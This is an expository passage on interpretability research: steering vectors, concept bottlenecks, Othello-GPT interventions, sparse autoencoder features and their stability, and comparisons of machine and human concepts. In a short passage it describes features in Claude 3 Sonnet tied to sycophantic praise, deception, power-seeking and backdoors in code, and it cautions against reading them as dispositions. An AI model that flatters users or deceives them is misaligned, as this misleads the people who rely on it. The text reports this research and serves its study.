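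Goyal and colleagues tested this on photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object, so they could calculate its true effect. Where the true effect was 0.69, the estimate was 0.65. A second version, which altered existing pictures instead of generating both pictures, gave only 0.35. The generative model may also learn the correlation it is supposed to remove and, for example, draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. They proposed two checks, one with a concept that must matter and one with a random concept that cannot, but passing both does not prove that an estimate is right. Some concepts also cannot change alone because they exclude each other.

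### Changing the activations

The causal concept effect measures how changing a concept in the input changes a network's output, without examining the network's internals. Even a thermostat would pass this test, since warming the room changes what it does. To find out whether a particular representation inside a network causes the change in output, researchers have to intervene on the network's activations.

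Let h be the activations for some input and v a concept vector of length 1. The dot product h · v measures how much of the concept h contains. If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the amount is 2. There are three common ways to change it:

| Intervention | New activations | Example | New amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the concept | h + αv | (2.6, 1.8), if α is 1 | 3 |
| Remove it | h − (h · v)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
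| Swap in the amount from another input, k | h + (k · v − h · v)v | (0.2, −1.4), if k · v is −1 | −1 |

Adding the concept tests whether its direction can change the output. Removing it tests whether the output normally depends on that direction, although another part of the network may hold a copy of the information and compensate. Swapping uses an amount of the concept that occurs for another input, so it is less likely to create activations the network never produces.

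### Flipping a disc in Othello

Othello-GPT, the network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves, is an early and unusually clear case. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A single disc can therefore determine whether a move is legal.

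Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because a network trained only on games that used three of the four possible first moves did almost as well on new games (0.02%). Non-linear probes read the board from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

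To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues gave it part of a game and picked a disc, such as a white one on the square E6. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They then ran the next layer, adjusted its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer. Finally, they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc were black.

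If the altered board allowed ten moves, Li and colleagues checked the network's ten most probable moves. Each illegal move among the ten replaced a legal one, so it counted as two errors. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, or about one illegal move in every 17 cases. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell to 0.06, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

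Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the same result with a much simpler method. They took their vectors from linear probes that label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". Adding the "mine" vector to the activations at every layer flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" vector erased one with 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an intervention. So the network's later computations respond correctly to the directions found by probing. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it had a weaker but still large effect, reducing the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

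Later work has mostly added to the evidence that models encode the Othello board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Decisions that must pass through named concepts

A radiologist may notice that what a network took for a bone spur in an X-ray is only a flaw in the image, and want to know whether its diagnosis would change without the spur. A probe cannot answer this. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that even when a probe reads a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. Their solution was to build the concepts into the network. One part, g, turns the input x into a short list of concept values, and a second part, f, computes the answer from that list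 alone:

answer = f(g(x)).

Anyone can then replace a value in the list and see what f does with it.

Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis on a four-step scale. The typical error was 0.42 of a grade for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. The restriction therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. When they replaced the model's values for two of the ten X-ray concepts with those radiologists had recorded, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This was a simulation, so it does not show how well a radiologist and a model would work together in practice.

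Corrections did not always help. Koh and colleagues trained both parts of one model together and gave the final answer far more weight than the concepts. The model's concept values drifted away from their intended meanings, and supplying the true values made its answers slightly worse.

A correction also shows only what causes the model's answer, which may differ from what causes the disease. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. A model could still rely on swelling to grade the arthritis, and correcting its estimate of the swelling could make the grade more accurate.

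### Leaks through the bottleneck

A bottleneck forces every decision to pass through units named after concepts, but those units can also carry other information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all the 4s and 5s from the data. The correct value of both concepts was then always "no", which doesn't help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the outputs of the two concept units should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

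This was possible because the values were probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first network might give the 9 a 0.02 probability of being a 4 and the 0 a probability of 0.001. These small differences contain information about the digit's shape, which the second network learned to use. The first network's training did not reward it for passing this information on, since Mahinpei and colleagues trained it before introducing the odd-or-even task.

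Leaks get worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept units for only two of them. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two concepts ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time. The bottleneck model did so 99.9% of the time, so its concept units must have carried information about the third number. Rounding every value to yes or no removes the most obvious way for information to leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about a picture.

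The 2025 paper *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* draws on a distinction between sufficient and minimal representations that explains the problem. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it retains nothing else. Training a unit to predict bone spurs encourages it to retain information about bone spurs, but doesn't discourage it from retaining other information too.

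*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test of whether a model's answers depend on what its concepts mean. The researcher shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a frog might get the concepts of a lorry, and retrains the model. If the answers do depend on the concepts' meaning, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten classes. An earlier type of bottleneck model failed badly, while the new design showed no sign of leaking other information.

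Some leaks may be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model without leaks may be unable to recognise reptiles. He proposes training models to also answer well when a person has supplied all the concepts, and argues that such models can be accurate and respond properly to corrections despite leaks. This is a good argument that leaks can be useful, but it does not justify the explanation "the model said reptile because of these concepts", since the answer also depends on information outside the labelled concepts.

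*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the incomplete list by letting the network learn its own concepts with a sparse autoencoder. The network computes its answer only from these concepts, and their contributions add up exactly to each label's score. In one picture, a concept for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Each concept's contribution is therefore known exactly, but people still have to work out what the concept represents.

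### Steering language models

Researchers can also steer a language model by adding a concept vector to its activations while it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. The steered model had to carry out ordinary instructions, and a second language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the instruction would get 0.

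They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. A method's detection score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
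| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This is strong evidence that a direction people can use to detect a concept may be a poor one for changing it. The difference of averages was no better than linear probes at detection but steered more than twice as well. This fits Pahde and colleagues' argument against using a classifier's direction.

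A model may use a concept even if its steering score for that concept is low. Gemma wrote about most of these concepts when asked. The low score may come from a poor vector or the wrong steering strength. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

The low score for sparse autoencoders depended heavily on how researchers chose and labeled the features. Wu and colleagues used labels that a language model wrote. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With tags from several of the forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, which had scored about 0.6 on the same model, though prompting still worked better. They also screened the features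 for their effect on the output, but skipping this step made little difference. A feature that was reliably active on posts about baseball usually made the model write about baseball too, so a well-labeled feature can be used both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Even if an intervention at a certain layer works, the model may not keep the concept there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun, gives a reason for this caution by examining causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a language model. A researcher might take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and add noise to the representation of "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris". The researcher then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If the answer comes back,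 that place seems to carry the fact.

Earlier researchers had used such results to decide which layer's weights to edit when they wanted a model to give a different answer, such as "Rome". Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not help identify the best layer to edit. Edits also worked in layers where, according to the tracing, the model did not store the fact. They then redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing more and more closely. In one version, the tracing results helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer predicted this far better.

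Both methods are causal, so this does not make the effects any less real. But restoring an answer is a different task from overriding it. A successful edit can't confirm that the fact was in the layer where tracing located it, because edits to other layers might have worked as well or better. The same applies to concepts. If a "flattery" vector works at layer 10, the model responds to flattery there, but it may normally rely on a representation at a different layer.

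### What a successful intervention shows about possession

The Othello experiments come closer to the philosophers' conditions than a probe can. On an inferential-role account, a player who thinks the disc on E6 is black must draw the right conclusions about which moves are possible. When Li and colleagues changed the disc, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. The network also correctly handled boards that legal play cannot produce. This is relevant to Evans's generality constraint, because the training data could not have included those combinations of discs. Getting a language model to mention baseball is much weaker evidence, because a writer can mention a topic without drawing any conclusions from it.

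A sceptic can reply that a forced change puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself, so its behaviour there reveals little about how it normally works. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc in Othello-GPT's representation of the board at one layer, but the next layer flipped it back, presumably because it could still use the unaltered representations of earlier moves. The flip lasted only after they repeated it at later layers.

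This objection does not easily explain why the predictions were so accurate, because random damage would be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves for a particular impossible board. The later layers must already have had some way of computing legal moves from a board.

It is less certain whether the network normally works this way. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move of a game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Yet changing the network's representation of the board at this stage still changed its predictions. They averaged 0.11 errors for the changed board, compared with 1.99 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms, or that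 it makes a rough guess early and uses the board to refine it. Under either explanation, an intervention can succeed through a mechanism that contributes little to the network's normal predictions.

To test this, a researcher could run a red bar and an otherwise identical green bar through the network and swap only their amounts along the "red" direction. If the output changes about as much as it does when the whole bar changes colour, then the direction accounts for the effect of colour at strengths the network produces by itself. Such matched pairs are hard to make with photographs but easier in chess, where two positions can differ by a single piece.

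## Finding concepts that nobody specified in advance

Probes and TCAV both need labelled examples of a concept that somebody already has in mind. A researcher who wants to know whether a network recognises basketball pictures by the ball collects examples of basketballs, and will test the players' jerseys only if it occurs to them that jerseys might matter. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a fixed list of concepts may miss new representations a model has learned. Discovery methods look for structure in the activations first, and people try to name it afterwards.

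### Clustering pieces of pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou, Kim et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method for finding concepts in images. For a label such as "police van", ACE takes about 50 photographs and cuts each one into segments, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, because a large segment may show a whole object and a small one only a texture. It then stretches each segment to the size of a full photograph and runs it through the network. ACE groups segments with similar activations into clusters and discards any that lie far from their cluster's centre. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept. Finally, ACE calculates a TCAV score for each cluster, using its segments in place of the examples that a person would otherwise collect.

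Each cluster contains segments that the network represents similarly, so the clusters could have been meaningless to people. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six segments, five of which came from the same cluster. Participants chose correctly 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym.

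Ghorbani and colleagues applied the method to 100 of the labels that Inception V3 recognises, and some of the results were surprising. In one, the most important concept for "basketball" was the jersey, not the ball. The researchers then looked at 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

They also scattered segments from each label's four most important clusters at random over a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 labels, the network correctly labeled more than 80% of these collages. Patches of zebra skin, for instance, were enough for it to answer "zebra". This is good evidence that the clusters matter to the network. It also suggests that the network's concept of a zebra, if it has one, doesn't require an animal with a body. However, a person who had to choose one of a thousand labels for the collage might also say "zebra".

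ACE can find only concepts that fill a patch of a picture, so it would miss "symmetrical" or "more than three players", however important they were.

### How much a set of concepts explains

A researcher could find ten important concepts and still miss most of what a network relies on. To measure this, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score. They describe each part of an input only by how closely its activations match each concept vector, and set weak matches to zero. A small extra network turns these concept scores back into activations, from which the rest of the original model computes an answer. Then

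completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that any such extra network can achieve, A_model is the original model's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model with ten labels is right 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time when it has to work from the concept scores. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Leaving out a single concept can reduce the score to 0, as it would for the model that reports whether a row of random digits contains an odd number of ones.

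Yeh and colleagues then searched for the concept vectors with the highest completeness. To make the vectors easier to interpret, they also favored vectors that were each close to a group of input parts and different from the others. They tested this on artificial pictures of up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the correct labels. People who looked at the picture parts closest to each vector identified all five shapes, compared with an average of three when the concepts came from ACE.

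For a model that was right about film reviews 90% of the time, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. One concept matched phrases with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another matched phrases with words such as "excellent" and "wonderful". A high score from the model means a positive review. Adding five phrases of the first kind to the end of each review lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding five of the second kind instead raised it to 0.68.

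They also divided the credit among the concepts by averaging how much each one adds to completeness over every possible order of adding them. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.5, B alone has 0.3, and both together have 0.9. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55, and B's share is 0.35.

High completeness is only weak evidence that a model uses these particular concepts. For the film reviews, a single vector meaning "about to answer 'positive'" would be almost perfectly complete but explain nothing. A complete set of concepts can also be unintelligible. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the model may then be relying on something hard to explain to people.

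A more general result applies to any method that breaks activations down into concepts and then rebuilds the activations from them. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, assume that a change in the activations changes the output by at most L times as much. They prove that

error in the output ≤ L × error in the rebuilt activations.

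If L is 2 and the typical error in the activations is 0.1, the typical error in the output is at most 0.2. Accurate rebuilding therefore guarantees that the concepts retain most of the information the model needs. But many sets of concepts could rebuild the activations equally well, and the result gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network may need to represent far more concepts than a layer has activations. It can do this by giving the concepts directions that are almost at right angles to each other, which causes little interference as long as only a few of the concepts apply at once. This is called superposition, and it would explain why one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the separate directions.

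It has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations, h, into a long list of feature values z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero and none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction, d, and adds up the results:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant. As Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training adjusts both parts to minimise an error of the form

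‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Without it, nothing would tie the features to the activations, and setting every feature to zero would minimize the loss. The second term penalizes each active feature, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second. They also equal twice the third direction. Both descriptions have a reconstruction error of zero, but the feature values add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the description with a single feature. Many newer versions have no penalty and keep only the largest few values, such as the top 64 out of 16,384.

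Nothing in this procedure refers to meaning, but researchers hope that a description with few features will also be one that people can understand. The procedure must fail when two features always occur together in the data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. If every text about the Golden Gate Bridge also mentioned fog, a single feature could stand for both.

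### Features in large models

The best-known dictionaries are those Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They extracted millions of features, some quite abstract. In a blog post on the study, Willison quotes its examples of features related to flattery: one for sycophantic praise, one for sarcastic praise and one for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind. Other features concerned bias, deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code.

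*Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against inferring too much from the existence of such features. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel about a liar, even if it isn't disposed to lie. A feature for sycophantic praise could activate because Claude is flattering a user or because it is reading an example of flattery.

According to their labels, the sycophantic praise feature comes from a dictionary of 1 million features and the sarcastic praise feature from one of 34 million. A dictionary's size affects which concepts researchers find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from an embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, the *Transformers* films and Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*.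 In a dictionary of 131,072, the films and the electrical devices had features of their own. The larger dictionary also contained hierarchies, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

### Training the same dictionary twice

If a dictionary lists the model's own concepts, training a second dictionary on the same model should produce roughly the same list. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can test this by changing only the random seed and training again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each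 time.

Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when it would be active, but its closest match in another dictionary was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

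Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and looked for each feature's closest match in every other dictionary. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

Unstable features were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with rebuilt versions that lacked some of the stable features, its predictions became much worse. Leaving out four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their being active less often, made little difference.

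With longer training, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after the researchers had increased the training data a thousandfold.

Together, these features span much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they are not simply noise. Similarly, two surveyors could each describe every point in a field exactly without sharing an axis, if one used north and east and the other used north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries reliably recovered the other 80. They also recovered the plane, but divided it up differently each time.

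The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the reference dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Checking only reconstruction quality would not have revealed this difference in features.

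### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that dictionaries find a model's own units. They assume that the activations for any text are a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large fixed set. They prove that, if the texts are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that rebuilds the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts. The atomic features are therefore the most economical description.

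They illustrate the idea with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. This person might coin "sidewalktree" for both, but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

On this theory, a dictionary that is too small for all the atoms should contain the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

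The theory also predicts that broad features, which often seem to break up as dictionaries grow, will return in even larger ones. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature detected nearly all the test examples that began with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, its closest equivalent detected only 24% of those that began with "ab", because "ab" now had a separate feature. Earlier researchers had taken such cases to mean that larger dictionaries divide concepts ever more finely. But as Peng and colleagues predicted, the broad feature came back in the largest dictionaries. The breakup also disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features per text, so it was probably a side effect of the researchers' settings, at least in this case.

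These results do not necessarily conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries have a *smaller* share of features in common. In all three studies, features that were active more often were generally more likely to recur. A large dictionary can contain all the frequently active features of a small one and still have a lower share of recurring features, because it adds so many rarely active ones.

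### Deriving the method from a theory

Sparse autoencoders assume that a description with few features will be meaningful. Liu and colleagues wanted a better reason for choosing one description over another. According to their theorem, a language model's activations are approximately a mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts. Their method, Concept Component Analysis (ConCA), tries to separate these log-probabilities without labels.

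ConCA also has an encoder, a decoder and an error with two terms, but it applies the sparsity penalty differently. In a sparse autoencoder, a value of zero means that a feature is absent. In ConCA, the values stand for logarithms of probabilities, so zero means that the concept certainly applies, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. For "The film was dull", a penalty on the size of the values would push both −0.02 for "negative" and −3.9 for "positive" towards zero, which would mean that the review was certainly both negative and positive. ConCA therefore converts the values back into something like probabilities, here 0.98 and 0.02, and penalises those instead, which favours descriptions in which few concepts are likely.

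Liu and colleagues tested ConCA with 27 sets of paired texts that differed in only one concept. They trained a classifier on these pairs to estimate each concept's log-probability, then measured how closely the discovered features followed the estimates. The correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 for the best version of ConCA and about 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. This comparison somewhat favours ConCA, because the same theorem justifies both ConCA and the classifier's estimates. On 113 other classification tasks with few training examples, ConCA often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

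The theory gives the features a definite meaning, which sparse autoencoders do not. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many different mixtures could produce the same activations, and they rely on sparsity to choose between them, as sparse autoencoders do.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a method that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, without trying to rebuild the activations. It measures the average effect of activations on what the model eventually writes, across many contexts (Bownds 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This ties each concept to an effect on the output from the start, but the method seems less suited to finding concepts that have no words.

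### Revealed or imposed?

This evidence could mean that a dictionary reveals concepts the model already has, or that it imposes one convenient description among many, much as a map-maker can divide the same land into counties or postal districts.

Recurrence alone doesn't show that features are a model's concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives the same answer every time on the same data, but nobody takes this as proof that those directions are concepts. Stronger evidence is that many sparse autoencoder features recur when the data change. When Peng and colleagues changed the texts, at most 15% of the principal components had a match, a far smaller share than for the sparse autoencoder features. This suggests that the recurring features depend on more than the choice of texts.

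The features must also reflect what the model has learned. To check this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence of a learned concept. But very few of the features were stable, so stability did distinguish the trained network from the random one.

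However, sparse autoencoders perform worse than one would expect if they had found the model's own concepts. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Probes should be better at detecting the concept a researcher has in mind, because they are trained on labelled examples. But if the model had a distinct unit for that concept and the autoencoder had found it, a single feature should do almost as well as a probe. Either the autoencoder missed the unit or the model divides things up differently from the researcher, and the comparison doesn't show which.

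The assumption that a model has a fixed set of atoms may also be false in some cases. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a dictionary has to represent a plane using separate directions, and there may be no single correct way to choose them. The unstable features in GPT-2 may be examples of this.

Each reading is probably right about some features. Common features that recur in dictionaries trained with different seeds, sizes and collections of text are good candidates for the model's own units, though interventions are still needed to show that the model uses them. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may describe the activations accurately without being a unit of the model. Most published examples are reported from a single dictionary, so readers usually can't tell which kind of feature they are.

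### Designing concepts into models

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that researchers should stop relying on discovering concepts in models and instead make concepts explicit parts of a model, which the model can represent and combine. In cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation that lets people sort things into categories, generalise and communicate, and that stays fairly stable over time and between individuals. People can also combine concepts systematically to think about things they have never encountered. Shani thinks the features recovered from language models fall far short of this, because nothing in the models' design requires features to be stable or to combine according to rules.

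Designers could do this at several stages. During training, a model could learn to predict a meaning that several phrases share, instead of a single next word. The architecture could include units for concepts, as concept bottleneck models do, or draw on a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. A finished model could work with whole concepts while generating text, an option that Shani considers underexplored. In each case, the concepts could come from people or from the model's own training.

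The strongest part of the argument concerns how concepts combine. A list of active features does not specify how they fit together, and neither would a more stable list. But language models may combine features in later computations that the list leaves out, so the list's limits do not prove that the model cannot combine concepts. The objection about stability is weaker than it looks, because some of the instability comes from the sparse autoencoders rather than the models.

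Shani accepts that building concepts into a model would not settle what it means for the model to represent one. A unit labeled "bone spur" can also contain other information, as the leaks in bottleneck models showed. Shani suggests testing designed concepts the way researchers test discovered ones, for example by retraining the model from a different random start.

Who chooses the concepts also matters. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed an image classifier, FaCT, that learned its own concepts. One of them responded to ships' masts, which the people who labelled the pictures had not marked and which a list written in advance could easily have left out. If people specified every concept in a medical model and no other information leaked through them, doctors might still learn from it a new way to combine the signs they know, but not a sign they had never thought of.

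## Whether a model's concept is the same as the human one

Researchers usually name a direction or feature with an ordinary word, such as "striped" or "mast". The name suggests that the model has the concept people express with that word, but a model's concept can match the human one in some ways and not in others:

- It may *apply to the same things*. A network's concept of a bird is like ours in this sense if it covers penguins and leaves out bats.
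- It may *have the same organisation*. People find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they think birds are more like bats than like buses.
- It may *support the same inferences*. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a bird will expect it to hatch from an egg.

A child may expect the same things of birds as everyone else but mistakenly count bats as birds. A network might identify birds as accurately as an ornithologist but have no representation of eggs, so it couldn't infer that birds lay them. On inferential-role accounts of concepts, that network would lack the concept of a bird.

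### A unit that tracks sentiment

In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language network that seemed to track how positive or negative a text was. Its activation correlated reasonably well with the human ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Hewitt and colleagues accept that "sentiment" is a decent label at first glance, but they would call the unit's concept sentiment_M (M for machine) as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment.

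Suppose a unit actually tracks whether the writer recommends something. In film reviews, recommending a film and writing positively about it nearly always go together. If only 3 sentences out of 100 do one without the other, the unit can match the "positive" label 97% of the time. The difference would be obvious in a letter of condolence, which can be warm without recommending anything.

Hewitt and colleagues do not show that the sentiment neuron has a flaw like this. However, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in VGG-16, an older picture classifier. The researchers used the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. People had already made 4.7 million such choices among 1,854 everyday objects. For VGG-16, the researchers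 found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice.

They then described each object by its values on a few dozen dimensions, adjusting the values until they predicted the choices. This gave 68 dimensions for the humans and 70 for the network. Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions by looking at pictures with high values, and many of the labels were familiar, such as "food-related" and "round". Several common interpretability techniques supported the labels. For example, heat maps highlighted the expected parts of pictures, and pictures generated to have extreme values fitted the labels.

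The differences appeared only when Mahner and colleagues compared each dimension with its closest human counterpart. Some animals scored high on the human "animal" dimension but very low on the network's. Cages and mesh also scored high on the network's dimension, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. So the network's dimension had passed the usual checks but did not apply to the same things as the human concept.

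The network and the people also often made the same choice based on different dimensions. People relied mostly on what objects are or what they are for, while the network relied more on how they look. Agreement about the odd one out is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept.

### Similarity judgements by people and language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to two chatbots. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs. The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the researchers used the 4.7 million that people had judged, or 0.44%.

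They fitted 66 dimensions to each chatbot's choices, to match the 66 from an earlier analysis of the human ones. If w_i lists an object's values on the dimensions, the probability that objects i and j form the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

e^(w_i·w_j) / (e^(w_i·w_j) + e^(w_i·w_k) + e^(w_j·w_k)).

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "red". A ladybird has the values (1, 1), a dog (1.5, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1.5). The ladybird is equally similar to the other two, so the dog and the fire engine each have a 45% chance of being the odd one out. Without the "red" dimension, the fire engine's chance rises to 69%.

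Du and colleagues found a similar difference. People had dimensions for red, white and black, but neither chatbot had dimensions for specific colours. ChatGPT-3.5 had little chance to develop them, because it was given definitions of kinds of object rather than descriptions of particular photographs. Gemini's input did show the colours, but it still did not organise objects by them. The chatbots also divided some categories more finely than people did, for example with a separate dimension for vegetables.

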